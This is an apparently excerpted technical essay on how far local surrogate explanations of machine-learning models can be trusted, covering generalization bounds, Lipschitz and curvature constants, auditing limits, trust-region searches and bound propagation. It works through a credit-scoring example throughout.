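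### Experiments and the problem of many inputs

To test those predictions, Li and colleagues trained neural networks on several regression datasets from the public UCI repository and explained them with linear functions, using normal neighbourhoods of various widths. For some widths, ρ grew roughly as m^0.2 without MNF becoming too large. The bound keeps improving with more data as long as ρ grows more slowly than m^0.5. When ρ grows as m^0.2, the complexity term shrinks roughly as m^−0.3, ignoring the logarithm, so halving it takes about ten times as much data, compared with four times for a surrogate fixed in advance.

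They also fitted explanations to half of the test data and measured them on the other half. MNF was higher on the unseen half, and on most datasets the difference narrowed as the neighbourhoods widened, as the second theorem predicts. Widening the neighbourhoods always worsened the fit on the data used for fitting, but over some range of widths it lowered MNF on unseen data, because each explanation was fitted to more points. So the narrowest neighbourhood, which has the lowest error on the fitting data, can be a poor choice for predicting the model's output at other points.

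On the Day and Music datasets, by contrast, MNF on unseen data rose at first, then fell and levelled off. The relationship in Day is close to linear, so a single linear function for the whole dataset does well. Li and colleagues suggest that something similar may be true of Music.

These results don't carry over to images. Li and colleagues warn that with high-dimensional inputs, practical neighbourhoods may hardly overlap, which makes the bound trivial. For example, suppose the d inputs are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the neighbourhoods are normal with standard deviation s. As the sample grows, ρ approaches (1 + 2/s²)^(d/4), which grows exponentially with d. The table gives ρ², the equivalent number of separate pieces.

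| Inputs | Neighbourhood as wide as the data (s = 1) | Half as wide (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | 243 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 59,049 | about 3.5 billion |

The complexity term is small only when the sample is much larger than ρ². With 20 inputs, even neighbourhoods as wide as the data would need far more than 59,049 points. Real inputs are usually correlated, which increases the overlap and may be one reason the experiments gave moderate values. The formula also shows that ρ eventually stops growing as the sample grows if the width is fixed, so a rate such as m^0.2 describes only the sample sizes that Li and colleagues tried.

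### Why bounds for large networks are often vacuous

A bound is vacuous if it permits every possible error, as when it limits a classifier's error rate to 300%. Classical bounds for large networks are usually vacuous. Many of them grow with the number of weights, which can far exceed the number of training examples. Rademacher complexity does not help much if it is calculated over every function the network could compute, because large networks can fit random labels. Bounds based on the size of the weights can be even worse. Bazinet and colleagues computed one for two image classifiers, and it was about 3 × 10⁸% for the one with a test error of 0.50% and 4 × 10²¹% for the one with a test error of 5.84%. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports a classical bound of 946.8% for a network with 4.2 million weights and a test error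 of 0.82%. The paper's new bound for the same network is 8.78%.

These failures concern a network's error relative to the true answers. They do not prevent us from bounding a surrogate's error relative to the network, because the network is then fixed and only supplies the labels, so only the surrogate's complexity matters.

Recent work has nevertheless made progress on the networks themselves, mainly by compressing the model or by using points held out from training. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used compression on a language model with four billion weights. They trained it on tasks such as mathematics and programming, then transferred what it had learned into an update about 14,800 times more compressible. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the compressed model's measured accuracy, but the compressed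 model kept only 84–97% of the original's performance. Zhu and colleagues have not shown that the method works for much larger models.

Finzi and colleagues obtained bounds for language models with up to 12 billion weights, and the bounds became tighter as the models grew. In their worked example, the training loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is a unit of prediction error, and a token is a word or part of one), and the bound is about 1.8 nats higher. Random guessing would give a loss of about 11, so the bound is informative, but it is nearly twice the training loss. The bound applies to a smoothed and compressed version of the model, and it covers new next tokens in the contexts of the training text, not new documents.

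Bazinet and colleagues bounded the original network's error by bounding the error of a simpler surrogate and adding the measured disagreement between the two. For the two classifiers with errors of 0.50% and 5.84%, the best bounds were 1.79% and 17.36%. Both came from surrogates trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest, which avoids a complexity term in the bound.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, also rely on held-out points. They train a copy of the network without part of the data, then classify the missing examples by looking up their nearest neighbours in the copy's last hidden layer. Their bound adds the error of this lookup, its disagreement with the copy, and the copy's disagreement with the full network. For one standard network, the bound was 8.0 percentage points above the test error on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten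 classes. Counting the copy's mistakes on the missing examples would give a bound at least as tight, but splitting the error into parts helps show where it comes from. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, make a similar trade-off. They bound a language model's loss through a sparse description of its internal activity, and acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model would give a tighter bound.

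The theorem in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) cannot hold for every model trained on the same data, although its statement requires it to. Than and Phan report upper bounds of 30–46% on the true error of 30 unmodified image classifiers with test errors of 12–30%. They divide the inputs into 200 regions and add an allowance to the training error. With their best regions, the allowance is 26.5 percentage points for every network, because its formula does not depend on the network. A lookup table that returns the correct class for each training image and one fixed class for everything else has zero training error, so the formula would limit its true error to 26.5%. With 1,000 classes, however, the table would be wrong on about 99.9% of new images. The likely cause of the failure is a step in the proof that replaces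 the trained model with a fixed one.

### From the average to one applicant

Individual errors can be large even when the average error is known exactly. By Markov's inequality, if the mean squared gap is M, the share of inputs with a gap of t or more is at most M/t². For example, a mean squared gap of 0.0004 between two probabilities is a root-mean-square error of 0.02, but it still allows gaps of 0.1 or more on up to 4% of inputs. The average alone can't give a tighter limit, because a surrogate that is off by exactly 0.1 on 4% of inputs and correct on the rest has this average.

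The credit example comes close to this extreme. The gradient surrogate's mean squared gap on the 100 imaginary applicants is 13.55, so by Markov's inequality at most 1.05% of them can have a gap of at least 36 points, and one applicant has a gap of 36 points.

The 4% figure also requires knowing the true average. If 0.0004 is the measured average on 5,000 fresh points, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the true average is at most 0.0177, and Markov's inequality then does not rule out a gap of 0.1 for everyone. A sharper inequality for small averages, which Bazinet and colleagues also use, lowers the limit on the true average to about 0.0015 and the limit on the share with gaps of 0.1 or more to about 15%. Counting the large gaps directly is better. If none of the 5,000 points has a gap of 0.1 or more, the exact calculation limits the share of such gaps to 0.06%.

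That remaining 0.06% could still be a recognisable group of people. More generally, the mean squared gap within a group can be as large as the overall mean squared gap divided by the group's share of the distribution. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, an overall mean squared gap of 0.0004 allows a gap of 0.04 within the group, or a typical error of 0.2. The remedy is to draw a separate test sample from the group.

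Assuming smoothness often does little to limit the error at a single point. Suppose the gap between surrogate and model changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the gap is 0.1 for one applicant, it is at least 0.05 for everyone within a distance of 0.05/L. An overall mean squared gap of 0.0004 rules out that 0.1 gap only if more than 16% of the distribution lies within this distance, and with many inputs the share is usually far smaller.

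All these limits apply to the distribution that supplied the test points. If no kind of input becomes more than c times as common, the average error can grow by at most a factor of c. If new kinds of input appear, there is no limit. Li and colleagues give the example of a model x₁ − βx₁x₂² and data in which x₂ is always zero. The surrogate x₁ is perfect on the data but can be wrong by any amount once x₂ changes. A surrogate fitted to other points can also be wrong on the data. A linear surrogate fitted to normal noise around the origin, with a variance of 1 in each input, gives x₁ a weight of 1 − β. If β is 3, the weight is −2, although raising x₁ by one unit raises the model's output by one unit for every input in the data.

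Zhu and colleagues report that their language-model bounds also fail when the tasks change. They show that a new labelled sample restores a guarantee, with no complexity term, if no one used the sample to choose the model. For a surrogate, the original model supplies the labels. A lender whose applicants have changed can get a new guarantee by running both functions on 5,000 of the new applicants, if no one refits the surrogate to them first.

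## Why are these bounds hard to obtain for the decision surface of a complex model?

The curvature bound on the tangent's error, βr²/2, covers every applicant within a distance r, whereas an average error is a poor guide to the error for a particular applicant. But the curvature bound is hard to use for a trained classifier. It limits the error in the score, while an applicant cares about the decision. It also needs a value for β, which no one knows for a large network. With many inputs, the neighbourhood where the bound guarantees a small error may contain almost none of the data.

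### From scores to decisions

Suppose a surrogate's score is always within ε of the model's. If the model's score is more than ε above the threshold, the surrogate's score is above it too, and the same holds below. So the surrogate and the model can label an applicant differently only when the model's score is within ε of the threshold. The share of applicants who get different labels is at most the share whose model scores fall in that band. The lender can estimate this upper limit by running the model on a sample of applicants.

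The two-piece surrogate for the credit model is off by at most 6.25 points, so its label is guaranteed to match the model's only for scores below 43.75 or above 56.25. Between those scores, it refuses debt-free applicants with incomes between about $29,300 and $33,300, whom the model approves. A much larger error can be harmless far from the threshold. The surrogate built from the gradient at $40,000 overestimates the score of an applicant earning $100,000 by 36 points, but both scores lead to an approval.

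The same error moves the decision surface further where the score is flatter. If the score rises by s per unit of distance, an error of ε moves the crossing point by about ε/s. Suppose the lender also offers a premium loan with a threshold of 96. The table gives the lowest income at which a debt-free applicant qualifies.

| Threshold | Model | Surrogate 3 points too high | Surrogate 3 points too low |
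|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $29,300 | $27,200 | $31,400 |
| 96 | $80,000 | $73,500 | $90,000 |

No one would qualify for the premium loan under a surrogate whose scores were 5 points too low, although every debt-free applicant earning $80,000 or more qualifies under the model.

A small constant means little by itself because its size matters relative to the margin, m, the gap between the score and the threshold. Dividing every score and the threshold by 1,000 also divides ε, L and β by 1,000, but every decision stays the same. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the label of a model with a single score cannot change within a distance of m/L. For a classifier with one score per class, m is the gap between the two highest scores and the distance is m/(√2·L).

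The earlier applicant, with an income of $40,000 and a debt of $2,000, has a score of 58 and so a margin of 8. One unit of distance is $10,000 of income or $1,000 of debt. The model is steepest at an income of zero, where it changes by 20.2 points per unit, so L is 20.2 and the approval is safe within 0.40 units.

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, use a bound β on the curvature to obtain a larger radius. The gradient at this applicant has length 12.4, so the tangent falls by at most 12.4r within a distance r. The model can be below the tangent by at most βr²/2, which is r² here. The approval is therefore safe as long as 12.4r + r² is less than 8, which holds up to 0.616 units, and the nearest refusal is 0.618 units away. The curvature method gives the larger radius only if β is small enough, below about 40 for this applicant.

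Both methods guarantee the label only in a region that the decision surface does not pass through. Closer to the surface, an error bound of ε ensures that the surrogate's boundary lies where the model's score is within ε of the threshold, but it does not determine the boundary's position or shape within that band.

### Why the exact constants are hard to compute

For a ReLU network, the Lipschitz constant L is the slope of the steepest linear piece. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

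Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, prove that the problem remains hard even for a simple network that adds up the outputs of its ReLU units. The gradient on each piece is the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on. L is therefore the length of the longest vector that can be made by adding some of the weight vectors. For weight vectors (3, 0) and (0, 4), L is 5, the length of their sum.

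A network with n units has 2^n subsets of units to consider, but known algorithms can skip most of them when there are few inputs. For 100 units, they need to check at most 200 sums with two inputs, but up to about 3 × 10²⁰ with 20 inputs. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana show that, under a standard assumption about computation, the exponent in the running time of any exact algorithm must grow almost in proportion to the number of inputs. These networks are convex, which makes it easy to find their lowest output but not their steepest slope.

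An estimate within a fixed percentage is easier to compute for these convex networks, but not for ReLU networks in general. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), approximating L to within any factor is NP-hard once a network has two hidden layers. Even a crude estimate could be used to decide whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives a positive output, which is also a hard problem. If the output is never positive, passing it through one more ReLU gives a network that returns zero everywhere, so the new network's L is zero. An estimate of that L within any factor must also be zero, so checking whether the estimate is zero would settle the question.

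These results concern the hardest networks, and L can be computed exactly for some small ones. *ExLipBaB* (2026) presents an algorithm that computes L exactly for piecewise linear networks. The user can stop it at any time and still have guaranteed upper and lower bounds on L.

### Why the easy estimate is so loose

Multiplying the norms of all the network's weight matrices gives a quick upper bound on L. The bound is valid because each norm is the largest factor by which that matrix can lengthen a vector, and ReLU units never increase the distance between two points. For ten layers of norm 2, the bound is 2^10 = 1,024.

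The product assumes that every layer stretches the signal as much as it can, which requires each layer to pass on the direction that the next one stretches most. It also doesn't account for which units are off. For example, two ReLU units can compute the absolute value |x| if one receives x, the other receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. The incoming and outgoing weights each have a norm of √2, so the product is 2. But |x| never changes faster than x, because only one unit is on at a time. Repeating the step ten times still gives |x|, with L = 1, while the bound grows to 1,024. With a margin of 1, the bound would then guarantee the label only within about 0.001 units of the input, while the true L would guarantee it within 1 unit.

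The gap can be much larger. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) tested a 30-layer network with random weights in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*. The product of its norms was about 3.07 × 10¹⁰, but the gradient at the centre of the test region had a length of 0.0015. That length is only a lower bound on L, since the network might be steeper elsewhere, and sampling more points would not remove this uncertainty. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that methods which extrapolate from sampled slopes often give tight estimates, but no guarantee.

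### How large a network can the tighter methods handle?

The LipSDP method gives much tighter guarantees by treating all the layers together. When the input to a ReLU unit changes, its output changes by between zero and one times as much. LipSDP combines these limits for all the units in one large optimisation problem, which bounds how much the whole network can amplify a change. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) explains that this problem grows with the number of layers and becomes too demanding for deep networks. A newer method, ECLipsE, works through the layers in order and gives bounds that are nearly as tight, without needing more memory for deeper networks.

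Xu and Sivaranjani adapt this approach to a ball around one input, which suits a local explanation. For each unit, they calculate the range of values it can receive for inputs in the ball. A ReLU unit has a slope of exactly one if it stays on across the ball and zero if it stays off. Knowing these slopes tightens the bound on the next layer. In the 30-layer network, the bound from the most accurate version fell sharply at a radius of 1/25, and in still smaller balls it came close to the length of the gradient at the centre.

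Their largest test networks had 70 layers of 120 units, about a million weights, but only five inputs. They also tested networks with three hidden layers of 128 units on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. For one of these networks, their method guaranteed the label over a radius that averaged about six times the one from the product of norms.

Bounds are even harder to obtain for the transformers behind language models. Brau and colleagues point out that attention, unlike the other standard layers, has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. Attention calculates its scores by multiplying quantities that depend on the inputs, and a product changes faster as its factors grow. Softmax, the step that turns these scores into weights, is not the cause, because it does have such a constant. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the constant is 1/2, and reports measured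 values as high as 0.4999 in the language model GPT-2.

Andric (2025) could not prove that every block of a real transformer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 over all its inputs, so *BlockCert* treats this as an assumption. For TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, Andric calculated simple upper bounds from the weights and certified local bounds for selected parts of some blocks.

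### Curvature bounds grow even faster with depth

A ReLU network has no curvature bound across its kinks, so β exists only for networks with smooth units. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a way to calculate a bound for such networks from their weights. Entesari and colleagues extend the idea to more general networks by combining the layers one at a time. If the output of an inner function goes into an outer one, then

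β of the combination ≤ β_inner · L_outer + β_outer · L_inner²

The first term appears because the outer function magnifies any curvature in the inner one. The second appears because the inner function can turn a small change in the inputs into a large move along the outer function's curve.

For ten layers, each with L = 2 and β = 1, repeating this calculation gives a curvature bound of 523,776. The bound then guarantees a tangent error below 0.01 only within a distance of about 0.0002. As with the product of norms, the true curvature may be far smaller than the bound.

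Entesari and colleagues reduce the bound by fixing one of the two compared points at the input of interest. For the smooth function tanh, the ordinary Lipschitz constant is 1, but the constant for comparisons with x = 2 is below 0.582. They apply the same idea to the gradient, which suits local explanations because the proof of the tangent's error bound only compares the gradient at other points with the gradient at the input being explained.

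### Why accurate regions can contain almost no data

Even with the exact constants, a linear explanation may be accurate only in a region too small to be useful. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) describes a local explanation as a region around an input and a simple classifier for that region. The local loss is the share of the data in the region on which the simple classifier and the model disagree. The local mass is the share of all the data that is in the region.

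Their main example has data on three spheres with the same centre, each equally likely. The middle sphere has a radius of 1, and the other two are slightly smaller and slightly larger. The model answers yes on the inner and outer spheres and no on the middle one. Take any input on the outer sphere, any ball that contains it and any linear classifier. For d inputs, where d is at least 5, the theorem states that at least one of these is true:

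- the local loss is at least 1/6
- the local mass is at most 3^(1−d)

With 20 inputs, 3^(1−d) is about 0.9 in a billion. A lender with a million applicants should not expect to find another applicant in the region.

One step of the published proof mistakenly uses a lower limit on the size of a patch of the sphere as an upper limit. A direct calculation for 20 inputs still supports the conclusion. A ball that contains 3^(−19) of the data cuts out a patch of each sphere that extends about 22° from the patch's centre. Over that patch, the sphere bulges by about 0.07, but the middle and outer spheres are only 0.0000007 apart, so a flat boundary can pass between them over only a very small part of the patch. Everywhere else, the boundary gives the same label to neighbouring points on all three spheres, so at least one of the three labels is wrong. Even the best flat boundary therefore has a local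 loss close to a third.

A person could explain this model perfectly in one sentence using the distance from the centre. The difficulty comes from requiring the explanation to be linear, not from any complexity in the model.

### Is the worst case typical?

The theorem depends heavily on the tiny gaps between its spheres. Suppose instead that the three spheres have radii of 0.9, 1 and 1.1. With 20 features, a ball of radius 0.95 can reach a point on the outer sphere and still contain about 30% of the data, nearly all of it on the inner sphere. An explanation that answers yes everywhere in this ball is wrong for only about 4% of the data inside it. The local mass is then about 350 million times the theorem's limit. But a reader would learn little from this explanation, because it gives no weight to any feature.

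Data with fewer effective dimensions also give larger regions. If the theorem's three spheres lie in a flat ten-dimensional slice of the input space, the theorem applies with d = 10 however many inputs the model has, and the limit rises to about 0.005% of the data. With d = 5, it is 1.2%. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that some explanations of low-dimensional tabular data can cover enough data for an outsider to check them. They expect images to be much worse, since a map of important pixels for one photograph seldom fits another. This is plausible, but they did not measure local mass on real images.

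### Training a model to be smoother

A developer can also make the problem easier by training the model so that its output changes slowly as its input changes. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, did this by limiting the norms of the weights during training. On CIFAR-10, one of their networks matched the accuracy of an ordinary network, about 45%, with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 instead of 7,618.8. It also kept more of its accuracy on images altered to mislead it. But 45% is low for this dataset, so the result does not show that a strong classifier could be equally smooth. On MNIST, Xu and Sivaranjani found that penalising large gradients gave smaller certified constants, and both the penalised and the ordinary network were at least 98% accurate.

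A transformer with 145 million parameters lost much more accuracy. With a Lipschitz bound below 10, it predicted 21% of the next tokens in internet text correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. To match the ordinary model, Newhouse and colleagues had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. The network's real sensitivity is probably far lower, because they calculated this bound by combining the limits for separate components. On one large batch of text, the largest value inside the network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer.

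On some data, a model cannot be smooth without losing accuracy. In the three-sphere example, a model that scores −1 on the middle sphere and +1 on the outer one needs an L of at least 2.9 million, because its score must change by 2 across the narrow gap between them. With an L of 10, classes with those scores must be at least 0.2 apart.

Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, which solve the problem of flat scores. The size of such a model's score is the input's distance to the decision surface, so a surrogate whose score is within ε of the model's can mislabel only inputs within a distance ε of that surface. But limiting the slope of the score does not make the surface flat. If one class lay on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a concentric sphere of radius 1.1, the distance from the centre minus 1.05 would be a signed distance score with L = 1, and its decision surface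 would be a sphere of radius 1.05.

Reducing the curvature addresses the tangent's error more directly. Entesari and colleagues add their curvature bound to the training objective as a penalty. Plumb and colleagues penalize the error of local linear fits, with a similar aim. Both approaches require training or retraining the model, so they cannot help a lender that must explain a model already in use that it cannot change.

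## Can anyone check or certify where an explanation holds?

A lender may want to know how far an explanation of its model holds, even if it cannot retrain the model. A regulator or a refused applicant may want to know too. What they can find out depends on their access to the model. An outsider may see only past decisions and their explanations, while an auditor may be able to run the model on any input. A developer can also read the weights.

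### Auditing from decisions and explanations alone

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider an outside auditor who receives n randomly drawn applicants, the model's decision on each, and a local explanation for each, including the region it covers. The auditor cannot run the model on anyone else.

The auditor aims to estimate the explainability loss, the share of applicants whose explanation disagrees with the model on at least a fraction γ of the people in its region. The loss uses a threshold because an average disagreement of 5% could mean either that every explanation is wrong for 5% of the people in its region or that one explanation in 20 is wrong for everyone in its region. The estimate may be off by up to ε, and γ has a similar small tolerance.

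The main theorem gives a lower bound on n. Let λ be the smallest local mass of any explanation. For every auditing method, and for almost any data with a continuous feature, some model and set of explanations will defeat the method at least a third of the time unless n is greater than about

1 / (2592 · λ^(1−8ε))

The number of applicants required therefore grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. With ε at 0.01, it is about 74,000 if λ is one in a billion and 42 million if λ is one in a trillion. The true number may be much higher, since the proof does not optimize the constant.

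Auditing is difficult because applicants rarely share a region. Suppose that in the first case, every explanation is wrong for 10% of the people in its region. In the second, half of the explanations are perfect and the other half are wrong for 20%. If γ is 15%, the explainability loss is zero in the first case and 50% in the second. But an auditor who sees one applicant per region finds errors 10% of the time in both. The auditor needs pairs of applicants from the same region to tell the cases apart, because the explanation is wrong for both members of a pair 1% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second.

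With a billion equal regions, two applicants will probably share one by the time the auditor has seen about 40,000. Because pairs appear this early, the proof uses harder cases, which look identical until the auditor has seen m applicants in the same region. A group of m is unlikely to appear until n is around λ^−(1−1/m). As ε shrinks, m grows and the required n moves closer to 1/λ.

A second theorem shows that auditing is possible when the regions are large enough. The auditor splits the applicants into two groups and uses the second to check the explanations of the first. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this takes about 1/ε² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²) applicants, where ε₁ is the relative tolerance on γ. If every region contains at least 1% of the data, γ is 20% and the tolerance is half of γ, the second term is 10,000. If the smallest region contains only a millionth of the data, that term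 rises to 100 million.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations and that an auditor needs more access to the model. Their own second theorem shows that this conclusion is too strong for a credit model whose explanations each cover 1% of applicants. The conclusion is more convincing for images. Their framework also assumes that the provider states the region where each explanation applies, which LIME and gradient explanations usually leave implicit.

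### When a few tiny regions do not matter

Because λ is the smallest local mass, one unusual applicant with a tiny region is enough to make the bound enormous. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) replaces λ with a measure of how little the regions overlap. The paper studies how much data is needed to estimate the average decision in the neighbourhood of each input. If an explanation predicts the same decision throughout its region, this average gives the local loss directly. For example, if the explanation predicts approval and the model approves 93% of the people in the region, the local loss is 7%.

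Let α be the size of the largest group of applicants in which none is in another's neighbourhood. Applicants whose neighbourhoods each have a mass of at most λ make up at most 2λα of the data. If α is 100, for example, at most 2% of applicants have neighbourhoods with a mass below 0.01%, so an auditor could ignore those neighbourhoods and leave out few applicants.

The amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to the sum of two versions of α. The first counts only sets of applicants to whom the possible models could assign every combination of decisions, and the second counts only sets in which each applicant has a neighbour with the opposite decision. If either is infinite, no amount of data is enough for every distribution. Many small, separate regions make both numbers large, so the result supports the pessimism about high-dimensional explanations.

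If the second number is infinite, even someone with the model's exact formula cannot learn the averages, because these also depend on how common each kind of applicant is. Access to the weights can therefore replace data only for questions about the model itself. Measuring how often an explanation fails for real applicants also requires data about the applicants.

### Searching for a trust region

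An auditor who can run the model can test it on any input in a region, instead of waiting for applicants who happen to fall there. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) use such tests to find a region for an explanation that comes without one. They look for the largest box, centred on the input being explained and equally wide in every direction, in which the gap between explanation and model stays within a limit.

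The method tests a small box by running the model on points inside it. If every point passes, it doubles the box's width and tests only the newly added part. If a point fails, it tries a width between that of the last box that passed and an upper limit set by the failing point. One example is the credit model's surrogate built from the gradient at an income of $40,000 and a debt of $2,000, with an allowed gap of one point. If one unit of distance is $10,000 of income or $1,000 of debt, the correct box extends one unit each way. Boxes that extend 0.5 and 1 units pass. At 2 units, the gap is too large in two-thirds of the newly added part, so ten random points there would all miss the error only about once in 59,000 attempts.

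Dhurandhar and colleagues compare three ways to choose the points:

- The uniform strategy spreads them at random over the region.
- The uniform incremental strategy picks random centres and samples around each, using more centres in each round.
- The adaptive incremental strategy also starts from random centres, but repeatedly drops the half with the best fit nearby and spends the remaining queries around the others.

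Under the uniform strategy, if the explanation fails on a share F of the tested region, each random point misses the failure with probability 1 − F. All Q points miss it with probability (1 − F)^Q, which is at most exp(−QF). Keeping this below 5% takes about 3/F queries, or about 3,000 when F = 0.001. If the explanation of a model with 20 inputs fails only when every input is in the upper half of its range, F is 2^(−20) and the auditor needs about 3 million queries.

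No one knows F in advance, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it by fitting a smooth curve to the errors at the sampled points. If no sample came near the failure, the curve can only extrapolate. The adaptive strategy helps if the error grows gradually towards the failure, because it can follow the trend, but there is no trend to follow if the model's output jumps, as a decision tree's does.

If the model has a known Lipschitz constant L, part of the region can be certified without querying the model. Per unit of distance, the model's output changes by at most L and the explanation's by at most the length of its weight vector, so an error limit of ε holds within a distance of ε divided by the sum of these two rates. For the credit model, this guarantees a distance of only 0.03 units, or about $300 of income. The curvature bound guarantees one full unit, which is the correct distance.

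### How well does the search work?

Dhurandhar and colleagues used real data to test image classifiers and two models for tabular data, one of which used 23 features to assess applicants for home equity loans. They compared LIME with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its features using a formula from game theory. The tests allowed a gap of up to 0.25 between probabilities, which is loose for a lending decision. LIME's boxes were typically larger. SHAP usually matched the model exactly at the input but became inaccurate at a shorter distance from it. LIME sometimes exceeded the limit even at the input, and in those cases it had no valid box.

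For the home equity model, explanations of other people inside a box shared, on average, 85% of their five most important features with the certified explanation, compared with 77% for people outside. Reusing one explanation for everyone in a box also saved about 80% of the queries that LIME would have needed. However, this test counted people as inside the box if their values for the most important 60% of features were within it, so many of the reused explanations went beyond what the search had checked.

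The main synthetic test is less reassuring than it looks. The gap between model and explanation was a quarter of the sum of the inputs, so it first reaches the limit of 0.25 at a corner of the box. The correct box for d inputs therefore extends 1/d in each direction. With 1,000 inputs and 10,000 queries per box, all three strategies returned about 0.001, the correct value. But random sampling could hardly have found the corner, since even in a box ten times too wide, only about one point in 20 million exceeds the limit.

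The accuracy probably comes from the rule for narrowing the search. After a failure, the method measures the failing point's distance from the centre along each input. Its new upper limit is the smallest of those distances that lies beyond the last successful box. If 1,000 distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest averages about 0.001, which happens to be the correct width here. When Dhurandhar and colleagues used the average or largest distance instead, the method overestimated the width in high dimensions. The method might therefore have returned too large a box for a model whose correct box was narrower than 1/d.

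### Guarantee boxes

A box with equal sides leaves out inputs it could cover when an explanation holds further in some directions than in others. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) gives each feature its own interval. In the credit example, the surrogate's error does not depend on debt, so the box could cover incomes from $30,000 to $50,000 and every debt from zero to $10,000, which is five times the area of the equal-sided box. It also shows that the weight on debt holds across the full range of debts, while the weight on income holds across only a fifth of the range of incomes.

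Havasi and colleagues can guarantee with 99% confidence, without knowing F, that the surrogate is within its tolerance on at least 99% of the box's volume. They test random points from the box, and the box fails if the surrogate is outside the tolerance at any of them. If the surrogate were within tolerance on less than 99% of the volume, the box would pass at all n points with probability below 0.99^n, which falls below 1% at n = 459. A test needs 459 points whether there are two features or 2,000. The search may test many candidate boxes, so they divide the 1% risk among the tests, and later tests need more points.

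The remaining 1% of the volume can matter a lot. With 20 features, the corner where every feature is in the upper half of its interval is less than a millionth of the box, so the test allows an explanation to be wrong everywhere in it. Real applicants may also occupy almost none of the volume. The lender's applicants, for example, all lie on a line when plotted by income and rent. A line has no area, so a surrogate could satisfy the guarantee and still be wrong about all of them.

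Finding the largest box takes much more computation than checking a given one. Havasi and colleagues prove that, for some models, even finding a box within a fixed factor of the largest volume takes on the order of "D choose D/2" evaluations, the number of ways to pick half of the D features. They construct that many models with different largest boxes, such that each evaluation can rule out at most one. The number is 252 for 10 features, about 185,000 for 20 and about 155 million for 30.

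Their algorithm looks for a large box rather than the largest one. It first finds an interval for each feature alone, then merges features into groups one at a time, searching only within the intervals it has already found. On five small datasets with 4 to 30 features, it averaged between 16,000 and 245,000 evaluations for each linear explanation of a random forest, compared with LIME's default of 5,000. On the 30-feature dataset, its boxes were on average about three times as wide per feature as those from a simpler method that expands a small box step by step.

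Havasi and colleagues also used the boxes to look for misleading explanations. They built surrogates that gave no weight to an important feature, then compared a model that ignored the feature with one that used it. The boxes were long along that feature when the model ignored it and much shorter when the model used it. The check is useful because the explanation alone would look the same in both cases. But they tested only inputs where the surrogate was wrong about the model that used the feature over more than 30% of the feature's range, so a difference was likely. One explanation that wasn't misleading also got a short box, because the algorithm doesn't always find a large one.

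### Proving a bound from the weights

No finite number of queries can rule out a narrow spike between the tested points. Someone who has a neural network's weights can rule one out by calculating limits on the output that hold for every input in a box. The simplest method, interval propagation, starts with the range of each input, works out the range of values each unit in the first layer can produce, and continues through the network. These ranges always contain the true values, but they soon become wider than necessary because the method ignores how the units' values depend on each other.

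Linear bound propagation keeps track of this dependence. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes how it treats a single ReLU unit. Suppose that the unit receives a value z between −1 and 3. ReLU bends only upwards, so the chord from its output at −1 to its output at 3 is never below it. That chord is 0.75z + 0.75. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is never above it. Choosing a slope of 0.75 gives

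0.75z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.75z + 0.75

The surrogate 0.75z + 0.375 lies halfway between the two lines, so it is within 0.375 of the unit's output for every z from −1 to 3. No line has a smaller maximum error, because the surrogate's error reaches 0.375 at −1, 0 and 3 with alternating signs. If z always had the same sign, the unit would be linear and the bounds would be exact.

For a whole network, the method substitutes these lines layer by layer. Where the next layer multiplies a unit's output by a negative weight, the upper bound uses the unit's lower line and the lower bound uses its upper line. This gives one linear function that is never below the network on the box and another that is never above it. For example, |x| on the interval from −1 to 1 can be computed as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The two units' upper lines, 0.5x + 0.5 and −0.5x + 0.5, add up to 1. Their lower lines, if we choose 0.5x and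 −0.5x, add up to 0. So the method proves that the output is between 0 and 1, while interval propagation gives a range from 0 to 2.

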